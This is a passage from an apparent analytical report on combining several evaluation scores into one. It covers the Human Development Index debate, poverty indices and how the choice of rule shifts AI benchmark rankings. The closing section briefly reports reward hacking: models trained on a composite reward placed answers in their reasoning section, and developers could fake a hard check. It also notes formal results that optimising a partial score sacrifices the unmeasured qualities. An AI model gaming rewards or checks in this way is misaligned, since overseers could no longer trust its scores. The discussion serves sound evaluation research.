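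Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four fitted any of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other, although there was a cycle among the rest. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group according to the application. This method produced a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets.

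Extraction Strength also ranks first among the unlearning metrics here, because it beats each of the other 11 on at least two of the three checks. The cycle among lower-ranked metrics does not affect this result.

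## Whether strength on one criterion may offset weakness on another

Even when two scores share a scale, an evaluator has to decide whether a gain on one can make up for a loss on the other. People who measure social progress have argued about this for decades, mostly over the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990.

### Three dimensions and a change of mean

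The HDI combines health, education and income. It measures health by life expectancy at birth, and education by the average years of schooling among adults and the years of schooling that a child starting school can expect. It measures income by gross national income per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. UNDP rescales each indicator with the min-max formula, but uses fixed minimum and maximum values, called goalposts, instead of the lowest and highest observed values.

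The table below shows the current goalposts from Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*. For income, UNDP applies the formula to logarithms, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as one from $10,000 to $20,000.

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three dimension scores, and since then it has been the geometric mean. UNDP's stated reason was that the arithmetic mean treated the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so a country could offset a given drop in its health score with the same gain in its income score, however bad its health already was.

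Letting strength on one criterion offset weakness on another can make little difference to a score, as India's Human Development Index (HDI) shows. According to Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026), the latest report gives India an HDI of 0.700, exactly the threshold for "high human development". The scores below are recalculated from the published indicators.

| Indicator | India, 2025 | Goalposts | Score |
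|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 72.5 years | 20 and 85 | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling | 13 years | 0 and 18 | 0.722 |
| Adults' schooling | 7.3 years | 0 and 15 | 0.487 |
| Education (arithmetic mean of the two) | | | 0.604 |
| Income per person | $10,332 | $100 and $75,000 | 0.701 |

The geometric mean of 0.808, 0.604 and 0.701 is 0.699, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The arithmetic mean is 0.704, which is 0.005 higher. India's HDI has risen by more than that per year on average since 2015, when it was 0.632 according to IANS's *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years* (2026).

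Countries with uneven scores lose more under a geometric mean. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Brunei scores 1 for income, because its income is above the upper goalpost, but only 0.69 for education. Georgia scores between 0.81 and 0.89 on all three dimensions. With an arithmetic mean, Brunei would be slightly ahead, at 0.847 to 0.845, but the published index uses a geometric mean, which puts Georgia ahead, at 0.844 to 0.837.

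### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, agreed that perfect substitution was a dubious assumption but objected to what replaced it. Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies an exchange rate between them, which is the extra income needed to keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated this rate for each country.

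The formula follows from the definition of the index. Let L be life expectancy, Y income per person, and L_0 and Y_0 their lower goalposts. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the scores. A small rise in L therefore raises the logarithm of the HDI by 1/(3(L - L_0)) per year, and a small rise in Y raises it by 1/(3Y ln(Y/Y_0)) per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year in dollars:

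V = Y ln(Y/Y_0) / (L - L_0)

With an arithmetic mean, the same steps give a formula that also uses the upper goalposts, L_1 and Y_1:

V = Y ln(Y_1/Y_0) / (L_1 - L_0)

The fraction after Y in the second formula is the same for every country, so a year of life is worth a fixed share of income, about 10 percent with the 2010 goalposts. In the first formula, the share depends on the country's position. The next table compares Ravallion's figures for the geometric mean with arithmetic-mean figures recalculated from the same data and goalposts.

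| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic | Value of a year, geometric | Geometric value as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47.0 | $18 | $0.51 | 0.3% |
| Liberia | $320 | 59.1 | $33 | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,200 | $8,800 | 11% |

If a policy in Zimbabwe raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year, the country's score on the new Human Development Index (HDI) would rise. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the index's implied value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. The new index raised the implied value of education, and *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that its value for extra schooling was many times the economic return.

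Much of Zimbabwe's extreme result comes from the lower limit, or goalpost, that UNDP set for income in 2010. The limit was $163, the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own. Zimbabwe therefore scored only about 0.01 for income, compared with 0.43 for health, and a geometric mean rises most when the lowest score improves. With a lower limit of $100, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been valued at about $3.70, which is still very low but seven times as much. The exchange rate therefore reflected an arbitrary choice of scale as well as a judgement about health and money. Ravallion also noted that other goalposts would have made the valuations less sensitive to the change in the type of mean.

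### Capabilities and prices

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UN office that produces the index, answered that these figures are not prices. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he described the HDI as an index of capabilities, the conditions people have for leading a life they value. In his view, income helps people obtain food, clothing and shelter but adds very little once they have those, so the huge gap between Qatar and Zimbabwe only reflects how little an extra dollar does for capabilities in a rich country. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, all of the team behind the 2010 report, later defended the new formula at greater length in a journal article. Ravallion replied in *The human development index* that some of the index's faults were new and others carried over from the old version.

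The appeal to capabilities explains only part of the gap. Under the HDI, a year of life is worth over 17,000 times as much in Qatar as in Zimbabwe. Qatar's income is about 450 times Zimbabwe's, and because the HDI uses the logarithm of income, the value of a year would differ by that factor even under the arithmetic mean. The remaining factor of 38 comes from the geometric mean. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) made the related point that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries. On the 2010 data, an extra year of life raises Zimbabwe's HDI by 0.0017, compared with 0.0053 if UNDP had kept the arithmetic mean.

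Rodríguez also gave an example in favour of imperfect substitution. A country that has just suffered a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should put more emphasis on health than before, and an arithmetic mean does not allow this. The example is persuasive, but Zimbabwe had suffered such an epidemic, and the new formula still put nearly all the emphasis on income. When a rule gives the most weight to the weakest component, that means the one with the lowest value after rescaling, which may not be the one in crisis.

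Ravallion had the stronger argument about exchange rates. He pointed out that substitution is entirely a matter of trade-offs, so UNDP could not defend the new formula for its treatment of substitution and then dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant. Rodríguez was right that an index of capabilities doesn't set a price on life. But the claim that 52 cents does as much for a Zimbabwean's capabilities as a year of life is no easier to believe than the claim that a year of a Zimbabwean's life is worth 52 cents.

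The new formula affected overall results less than these exchange rates suggest. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one. Ravallion objected that many African countries had still seen a sizeable drop. Both can be right, because the change also lowered the world average.

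Ravallion's alternative was an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each score to a power r between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This is a power mean with p = r, minus the final root, so it ranks countries the same way. Its exchange rates therefore lie between those of the arithmetic and geometric means, and one zero score doesn't make the total zero. Ravallion's version also drops the logarithm of income, and Rodríguez complained that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for this. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Plausible exchange rates don't guarantee a plausible ranking, so it makes sense to examine both when assessing an aggregation rule.

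### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto, statisticians at Italy's national statistics institute, proposed keeping the arithmetic mean and subtracting an explicit penalty. In the original version of their index, they standardise each component so that it averages 100 across countries, with a standard deviation of 10. If M is the average of a country's standardised scores and S is their standard deviation, the index is:

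M - S²/M

The penalty is subtracted from the average, or added when the index measures something undesirable such as poverty. Unlike a geometric mean, this method lets readers see the average and the penalty separately. The penalty is S²/M, the variance of a country's scores divided by their mean, which is roughly how far a harmonic mean falls below an arithmetic mean when the scores are close together. A country with standardised scores of 110, 110 and 80 has an average of 100 and gets 98, close to its harmonic mean of 97.8. The penalty is mild because standardised scores are so far from zero. This country is two standard deviations below average on one dimension but loses only a fifth of a standard deviation for its imbalance.

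Standardising also changes which candidates count as unbalanced. Among the 12 unlearning metrics, Truth Ratio would get 104.1 minus a penalty of 0.9 on the Mazziotta-Pareto index, and Paraphrased Probability would get 99.0 minus 4.2. Paraphrased Probability gets the larger penalty because it is the worst of the 12 on faithfulness and the best on relearning. It was ahead, by 0.73 to 0.67, with a flat harmonic mean of the original scores. On this index, a candidate is balanced if it does about equally well on every component compared with the other candidates. This is reasonable for comparing regions of Italy, but an auditor usually wants to know whether a metric is good enough, which doesn't depend on how the other eleven did.

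### Counting shortfalls

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for measuring poverty that doesn't average achievements at all. It has four steps:

1. Set a cut-off for each indicator, such as six years of schooling, and count a person as deprived if they fall below it.
2. Add up the weights of the indicators on which the person is deprived.
3. Count the person as poor if this sum reaches a second cut-off, k.
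4. Multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of weighted deprivations among them.

If 20 percent of people are poor, and they are deprived in half of the weighted indicators on average, the result is 0.10.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses this method with ten indicators and a k of one third. It gives nutrition and school attendance a weight of 1/6 each, and cooking fuel, sanitation, housing and other living conditions 1/18 each. People who lack only four of the living conditions are therefore not counted as poor, but people deprived in both nutrition and school attendance are. Open Magazine reports that 16.4 percent of Indians are poor by this measure.

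A surplus on one criterion cannot offset a deprivation on another, because the method ignores how far a person is above each cut-off. Twelve years of schooling does no more than six to offset the lack of a toilet. The method also works with ordinal data, since it only uses which side of each cut-off a person is on.

It also combines the indicators for each person before it averages over people. The HDI averages over people first, so it can't show whether the people with poor health are the same ones who lack schooling. The order matters when a score needs to reflect whether things occur together, as with AxBench's texts.

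For validity checks, the method's weakness is that it ignores how far a score falls below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 on each check, seven of the 12 unlearning metrics fail exactly one check, so counting failures can't distinguish between them. With a cut-off of 0.6, ZLib, MinK and LOSS fail two checks, while MinK++ fails only one, although it ranks last by every mean and by the minimum. Alkire and Foster have versions that measure the size of each shortfall, but these need more than ordinal data.

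### Weights as exchange rates

When an index is a weighted sum, its weights are exchange rates between units of its components. If components i and j have weights w_i and w_j, it takes w_i/w_j units of j to offset the loss of one unit of i. Whether the weights make sense therefore depends on how large the units are. Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that such weights are not degrees of importance, although the people who set them usually think of them that way.

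The old HDI formula gave health and income a weight of one third each, which seems to mean that they are equally important. With today's goalposts, that formula would make a year of life expectancy worth 10.2 percent of a country's income. If UNDP raised the upper goalpost for life expectancy from 85 to 95 years, the weights would still be one third, but a year would be worth only 8.8 percent. Someone who asks a panel of experts how important health is and uses their answers as weights in a sum has not asked them about this exchange rate.

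Munda and Nardo concluded that weights can express importance only if the rule for combining criteria treats them as votes. Such a rule is a weighted form of pairwise majority voting, which selects the overall ranking that agrees best with all the pairwise votes. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so a huge lead on one criterion can't offset small deficits on two others.

This kind of voting is called non-compensatory, but it offers little protection against a failed check. With equal weights, Truth Ratio beats Paraphrased Probability by two votes to one, even though it scores 0.43 on relearning and Paraphrased Probability scores 0.98. A metric with a faithfulness score of zero would also beat a sound rival if it were even slightly better on the other two checks. Voting stops a metric from offsetting a weakness through the size of its strengths, but not through their number. An evaluator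 who wants to rule this out also needs a veto or a gate.

### The handbook and the dashboard

Nardo was also the lead author of the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), published by the OECD and the Joint Research Centre. The handbook recommends different rules for different purposes. A weighted sum is suitable when the components have the same unit and the user accepts full compensation, and a geometric mean is suitable when the user wants to limit compensation. If several goals are equally legitimate and important, the handbook says that a non-compensatory method may be necessary, especially when the components are as different as physical, social and economic data. It treats weights as value judgements whatever statistical method produces them. It also recommends testing how much the choices made in building an index affect the results, and letting readers trace the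 index back to its components.

This advice depends on the evaluator knowing whether compensation is acceptable. The handbook can't be used to determine this for a given pair of validity checks, but it makes clear that someone has to decide before choosing a formula.

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi advised the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, on how to measure economic performance and social progress. For sustainability, it recommended a dashboard, meaning a small set of separate indicators, rather than a single number. It compared a combined measure of present well-being and sustainability to a car instrument that merges speed and remaining fuel into one reading, which would be no use to the driver.

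Supporters of profiles often cite the commission, which preferred a dashboard but did not reject all totals. It asked statistical offices to supply the data people would need to build different quality-of-life indexes. It also acknowledged that dashboards lack the appeal of a headline figure.

Results from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) support both sides of this question. The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. That is the slowest progress since the index began, outside the pandemic years, and a single series makes the slowdown easy to see. But the report introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, on which countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same, 0.62 and 0.61, despite having different strengths, so a government could learn little from these totals about what to improve.

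### Value judgements and failed checks

Anyone who combines validity checks into one score can calculate how much gain on one check offsets a given loss on another, and ask whether that trade-off is defensible, as Ravallion did for the Human Development Index.

The justification for compensation doesn't carry over so easily to validity checks. Health, education and income are each worth having, and a low level of one doesn't make the others worthless or false. People can reasonably disagree about how much income a year of life is worth, and a democratic government may settle the question by a vote. A failed validity check is often a different kind of problem, because it can change what the other scores mean. Stable readings from an unfaithful metric are not evidence of forgetting, however much we value stability. The closest equivalent in the HDI would be a fault in the death records from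 which UNDP gets life expectancy, which a higher education score could not offset.

An arithmetic mean can't represent this dependence, because 0.1 of extra stability adds the same amount whether faithfulness is 0.95 or 0.5. One remedy is to rescale faithfulness so that guessing scores 0, then multiply it by the harmonic mean of the two stability scores. Stability then counts in proportion to how much better the metric is than guessing. Extraction Strength would get 0.67, Truth Ratio 0.53 and Paraphrased Probability 0.31. A metric that always returns the same value would get 0, compared with 0.67 under Dorna and colleagues' formula. This zero point is easier to justify than UNDP's $163, because guessing means the same thing for every metric.

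Some validity checks resemble welfare dimensions. Once a metric is clearly faithful, an auditor may reasonably accept somewhat less stability under quantisation in exchange for more under relearning, depending on what outsiders are likely to do to the model. Ravallion's question is then the right one. For example, choosing Paraphrased Probability over Extraction Strength means giving up 0.21 of faithfulness and 0.35 of stability under quantisation to gain 0.30 of stability under relearning. An auditor who sees these figures may well refuse the trade.

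## How far the choice of rule changes the results

If every plausible rule ranks the candidates in the same order, an evaluator doesn't have to decide which trade-offs are defensible. Two benchmark papers from 2026 report nearly that result, but a third finds that the scoring rule can rearrange a leaderboard.

### Two benchmarks on which the rules nearly agree

In *ATLAS*, Huang and colleagues ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three category scores, then ranked them again with other rules. Park and Kim did the same with the 42 models and seven components of *PRISM-VLM*. The table gives the rank correlation between each alternative ranking and the harmonic ranking. The number in brackets, where the papers report it, is the most places any model moved.

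| Rule | *ATLAS*, up to 128,000 tokens | *ATLAS*, up to 1 million tokens | *PRISM-VLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.998 (2) | 0.999 (1) | 0.992 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 (3) | 0.997 (1) | 0.972 (10) |
| Minimum | 0.945 (7) | 0.988 (2) | 0.946 |

Huang and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, from which we can work out how many pairs of models change order. At 128,000 tokens, switching to the arithmetic mean reverses 4 of the 325 pairs, and switching to the minimum reverses 31. In the *PRISM-VLM* ranking, Gemini 3 Flash leads under all four rules, and the same four models take the first four places under all three means.

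The *ATLAS* test is a mild one, because the rule combines only three category averages, which already hide any unevenness within a category.

Changing what *ATLAS* measured moved some models further in the ranking than switching between the three means did, though not further than switching to the minimum. When Huang and colleagues dropped the category for realistic tasks of fixed length, Kimi-Linear rose from 24th to 18th. Extending the longest input from 128,000 to 1 million tokens changed the rank of 20 of the 26 models and moved GPT-5.2 from fourth to eighth.

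### What a high rank correlation leaves out

A single model can move a long way without lowering a rank correlation much. For n models, the correlation is:

1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

In Spearman's rank correlation, d is the number of places each model moves between two rankings. If one of 42 models rises ten places and the ten it passes drop one place each, Σd² is 110 and the correlation is still 0.991.

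Claude Haiku 4.5 is probably the model that moves ten places in *PRISM-VLM*. It ranks 36th by harmonic mean, with 0.31, and about 26th by arithmetic mean, with 0.55. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, since the 95 percent interval for its harmonic rank is 35th to 36th. The difference comes from its score of 0.078 for sticking to a correct answer when the user pushes back. Its other six scores are between 0.37 and 0.84.

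As with Gemma-3-4B, this low score depends on what counts as a failure. Haiku usually gave up its answer before the user had suggested a wrong one. Park and Kim estimate that it resists the suggestion itself at a rate of 0.29 on the questions where the user got as far as making one, or 0.78 if every case where it gave up earlier counts as resistance. Haiku's harmonic mean would be 0.51 with the first estimate and 0.61 with the second.

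Using the more generous definition for all 42 models gives a ranking that correlates at 0.88 with the published one, and leaving the component out gives 0.89. Both modifications change the ranking more than any switch of rule in the table, so an evaluator with limited time should probably check this component before reconsidering the mean.

### Two coding benchmarks that disagree

GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether coding agents can make real software run faster, and both compare the agent's patch with a reference patch from the software's developers. GSO counts the tasks on which the agent's patch works and is at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference's speedup, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean over 498 tasks.

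Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared the eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards. The first three rows below are their results, as is the count of eight reversed pairs. The correlation in the fourth row and the remaining figures in the last two rows were calculated for this report from their published SWE-fficiency results.

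| Comparison | What differs | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two official rankings | Tasks and rule | 0.452 | 9 |
| Both benchmarks under GSO's rule | Tasks | 0.762 | 6 |
| Both benchmarks under the harmonic rule | Tasks | 0.238 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency with floors of 0.001 and 0.5 | Floor constant | 0.60 | 8 |
| SWE-fficiency, harmonic rule and count of tasks won | Rule | 0.40 | 11 |
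| SWE-fficiency, harmonic rule with floor 0.5 and count of tasks won | Rule | 0.90 | 3 |

Chen and colleagues got the figure of 0.238 by applying SWE-fficiency's harmonic rule to the GSO results and comparing the resulting ranking with SWE-fficiency's official one. Both rankings use the same rule, so the low agreement reflects the different tasks. Under GSO's rule, the rankings from the two sets of tasks agree much better, at 0.762, which suggests that the harmonic rule makes a ranking depend more on which tasks are in the benchmark. But there are only eight submissions, and the gap between 0.238 and 0.762 comes from five pairs of them.

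To isolate the rule's effect, we need to score the same results in two ways. Ranking the SWE-fficiency submissions by the number of tasks on which they beat the reference reverses the order of 11 of the 28 pairs in the official ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 falls from first to fifth, and Gemini 3 Pro rises from seventh to third. The effect is far larger than in *ATLAS* or *PRISM-VLM*.

Most of the change in scores under the harmonic mean comes from the floor constant. A task at the floor adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals, while a task that matches the reference adds 1. A submission that matched the reference on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 498/1,497, or 0.33. In each of the eight submissions, the worst ten tasks make up between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task makes up a third of the sum, and removing it would raise the score from 0.225 to about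 0.34.

Chen and colleagues tried, but don't recommend, a floor of 0.5, which stops any task from adding more than 2 to the sum. With this higher floor, the harmonic ranking and the count of tasks won disagree on 3 pairs instead of 11, so most of the disagreement comes from tasks that would otherwise add more than 2.

A user who fears severe slowdowns might still want a harsh penalty. But SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as no change to the software, so the penalty for failing depends on how much the reference speeds up the program. If the reference makes a program 500 times faster, a failed patch scores 0.002 and adds its reciprocal, 500, to the sum. If the reference makes it twice as fast, the same failure scores 0.5 and adds 2. In either case, a user whose tests catch the broken patch would lose only the missed speedup.

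### Why the rules agree when components move together

The usual rules can disagree only about pairs of systems in which each wins on some component. Such pairs are rarer when the components rise and fall together. For two components with normally distributed scores and a correlation of r, the share of pairs that both put in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The share is 50 percent when r is 0 and 86 percent when r is 0.9.

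AI benchmarks are often in the upper part of that range. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.73 rank roughly 77 percent of pairs of models in the same order.

The *ATLAS* results fit this explanation. At 128,000 tokens, the rankings for basic skills and for length-controlled applications correlate at 0.74, and the minimum agrees with the harmonic mean at 0.945. At 1 million tokens, these figures rise to 0.88 and 0.988. In *PRISM-VLM*, the component that moved Haiku down ten places hardly correlates with the others, and the arithmetic and harmonic rankings agree less well.

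Epoch's median may be too high for someone choosing between current models. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Its data for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and any sensible rule would rank the second higher. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common. A buyer comparing this year's best models will probably find more disagreement between benchmarks and between rules.

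### One scale for general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses these correlations to put models on a single scale. It doesn't average the scores. Instead, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(C - D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, using the results of models that have taken several benchmarks to determine which benchmarks are harder. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, which no mean can do. According to the index's documentation, it now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four.

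The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no maximum, so Epoch can keep comparing models after they reach the ceiling of the older benchmarks.

In Epoch's data, the index's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46. If a model does worse on one benchmark than its general capability predicts, the curve treats the shortfall as a deviation, not as a separate weakness to report. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. When the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

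### Safety benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

A single factor summarises safety results much less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory uses a curve like Epoch's for each question, based on the question's difficulty and the model's ability. Across the 134 models with complete results, one factor explains 47 percent of the variation in ability and three explain 77 percent. The researchers interpret the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context.

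Two of the benchmarks, AHB and TruthfulQA, correlate at -0.56. AHB tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common falsehoods. By the formula above, the two benchmarks rank about 69 percent of model pairs in opposite orders, so the choice of rule could matter for most comparisons.

The problem is clearest in benchmarks of refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores correlate with those of the other two at between -0.67 and -0.77. Averaging the three therefore cancels out part of the signal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen questions, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard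 scores, so that a high score always meant more refusals, raised the correlation to 0.96.

The reversed version is a better measure of strictness, but it would be a bad measure of safety because a model that refused everything would get the top score. When components agree, a composite score is easier to estimate and depends less on the choice of rule, but that agreement doesn't make a high score desirable.

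With the original directions, the rule has a large effect. Suppose a strict model scores 0.95 on both harmful-request benchmarks and 0.20 on OR-Bench-Hard, while a balanced one scores 0.70 on all three. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.70, but the strict model's harmonic mean is 0.42 and its minimum is 0.20. The arithmetic mean also counts refusal of harmful requests twice, because two of the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Someone running a public chatbot and someone screening requests about dangerous chemicals could reasonably want different balances, so two separate scores would serve them better.

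### Uneven results inside one benchmark

All these comparisons start from benchmark or category scores, which can hide unevenness of their own. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, grouped the questions within each of 19 benchmarks by how similarly a model responds to them, and measured how evenly 36 models performed across the groups. Their measure, Harmony, gives each group a share p_i:

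p_i ∝ w_i exp(-((s_i - m)/b)²)

Here w_i is the group's share of the questions, s_i is the model's score on it, m is the model's overall score, and b sets how far from m a score must be to count as distant. Harmony is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum, so it is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one group's share is nearly 1.

The researchers then removed questions that were very similar to others, taking more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a high-Harmony benchmark of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. A model's score on PubMedQA depends partly on how many near-duplicates the benchmark contains, and no rule for combining benchmarks can correct this.

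Harmony has two limitations as a warning sign. First, it depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their scores. If one of two groups contains nine tenths of the questions and the model does equally well on both, the average describes the model's performance perfectly, but Harmony is only 0.47. Second, Harmony largely ignores how big the differences are, because b grows with the typical spread of the scores. With three groups of equal size, scores of 65, 70 and 75 give a Harmony of 0.98, and so do scores of 40, 70 and 100, so anyone worried about a weak area needs to see the group scores.

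Those scores can reverse a ranking. On college physics questions, Qwen3-14B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B by 69.6 to 58.8 percent overall, but the smaller model leads on special relativity, by 71.4 to 57.1 percent, and on electromagnetism, by 83.3 to 66.7. In college biology, where Harmony is higher, the ranking is nearly the same in every group. The physics reversals are weak evidence because the percentages fit groups of seven and six questions, in which case each reversal would come from a single answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give a good reason to compare models group by group within a benchmark, but the groups must be large enough to support a comparison.

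### Checking a ranking before relying on it

An evaluator can find out how much the rule matters with very little extra work once the component scores exist:

1. Choose the main rule and its floor constant, if it needs one, before seeing the results.
2. Recompute the ranking with the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum. If any scores are zero or close to it, try at least two floors.
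3. Report the largest change in rank and the number of reversed pairs, as well as the rank correlation.
4. Look at the component scores of the systems that moved most.

The last step is the most informative. A system may move because of a real weakness, which users need to know about, or because of a doubtful definition, as may be true of Haiku. On SWE-fficiency, the same step would identify the few tasks near the floor.

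Repeating the comparison with only the candidates someone might choose also helps, because weak candidates inflate the correlation. If the same candidate ranks first under every rule, as Extraction Strength does among the 12 unlearning metrics, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. This agreement doesn't show that the winner is good enough, because all the rules use the same component scores, including any errors in them.

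Some rank reversals will be noise. When Chen and colleagues ran the reference patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks met the benchmark's own validity rule every time. An evaluator can resample the test items and recompute the ranking, as Park and Kim did, to see how much a system's rank varies under a single rule. A two-place move between rules means little if resampling alone often moves the system three places.

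## When the single score becomes a target

Changing the rule for combining checks can reorder unchanged candidates. When developers, governments or training algorithms try to raise a composite score, the rule also affects how the candidates change. Lonkar proved that an average can rank a system that completely fails one criterion above a sound system. Optimisation can push systems towards that kind of profile if the failing criterion is hard to improve.

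### One unit of effort and two criteria

Suppose a developer has one unit of effort to divide between two criteria. Putting it all into the first raises that score from 0 to 1, but putting it all into the second raises that score only to 0.5. The table shows the split that gives the highest total under each rule.

| Rule | Effort on the first | First score | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
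| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the developer devotes a share e of their effort to the first criterion and the rest to the second, the scores are e and (1 - e)/2. Their arithmetic mean is (1 + e)/4, which is highest when e is 1 and the second criterion gets nothing. The harmonic mean is highest when 1/e + 2/(1 - e) is lowest, which happens when (1 - e)/e equals √2.

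More generally, suppose a point on the second criterion takes k times as much effort as a point on the first. Under a power mean with p below 1, the best ratio of the first score to the second is then k^(1/(1-p)). With k = 10, the ratio is 10 for the geometric mean and about 3.2 for the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, both scores reach only 0.09, and ten elevenths of the effort goes to the second criterion. That split makes sense if the second criterion is essential, but it wastes effort if the criterion is a minor convenience.

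Diminishing returns make the best split of effort under the arithmetic mean less extreme. Suppose the scores grow with the square root of effort, as √e and ½√(1 - e). The best split is then 0.8 to 0.2, with scores of 0.89 and 0.22. Some work on the second criterion is now worthwhile because the first gains there take little effort.

No rule helps if the developer can fake a check. In the original example, suppose faking the second criterion raises its reading by 1 per unit of effort without improving anything. Under the minimum, the developer does best to split effort equally between improving the first criterion and faking the second. The total rises from 0.33 to 0.5, while the real second score is 0. Under the arithmetic mean, faking gains nothing because the total was already 0.5. A strict rule makes a difficult criterion count for more, which also increases the incentive to fake it.

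Whatever rule combines the scores, a criterion missing from the total improves only if work on the other criteria happens to improve it. Developers often notice the gap only afterwards. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe models trained with a reward for answering medical questions correctly in a set format. Some of the models stated the answer in the section meant for reasoning. Penalties for this and for reasoning outside that section made both less common, but such penalties cover only shortcuts that someone has already seen.

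### Work that nobody measures

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills the tests cover. Teachers may also fake results, as one in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

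In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker's cost C depends only on total attention, t_1 + t_2. If measured performance rises one for one with attention, a worker who does both tasks must earn the same from a little more attention to either:

α_1 = α_2 = C'(t_1 + t_2)

If nobody can measure the first task, its bonus rate α_1 is zero, so the second task's rate α_2 must also be zero or the worker will abandon the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without those qualities. They prove that the best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

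The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. This doesn't hold for a model in reinforcement learning, which learns nothing from a reward that never varies. The result also assumes that the tasks compete for attention. If working on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task does less harm and may help with both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person values several attributes of the world, but the system's score includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system can't improve everything at once. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could lower that attribute further to raise one in the score.

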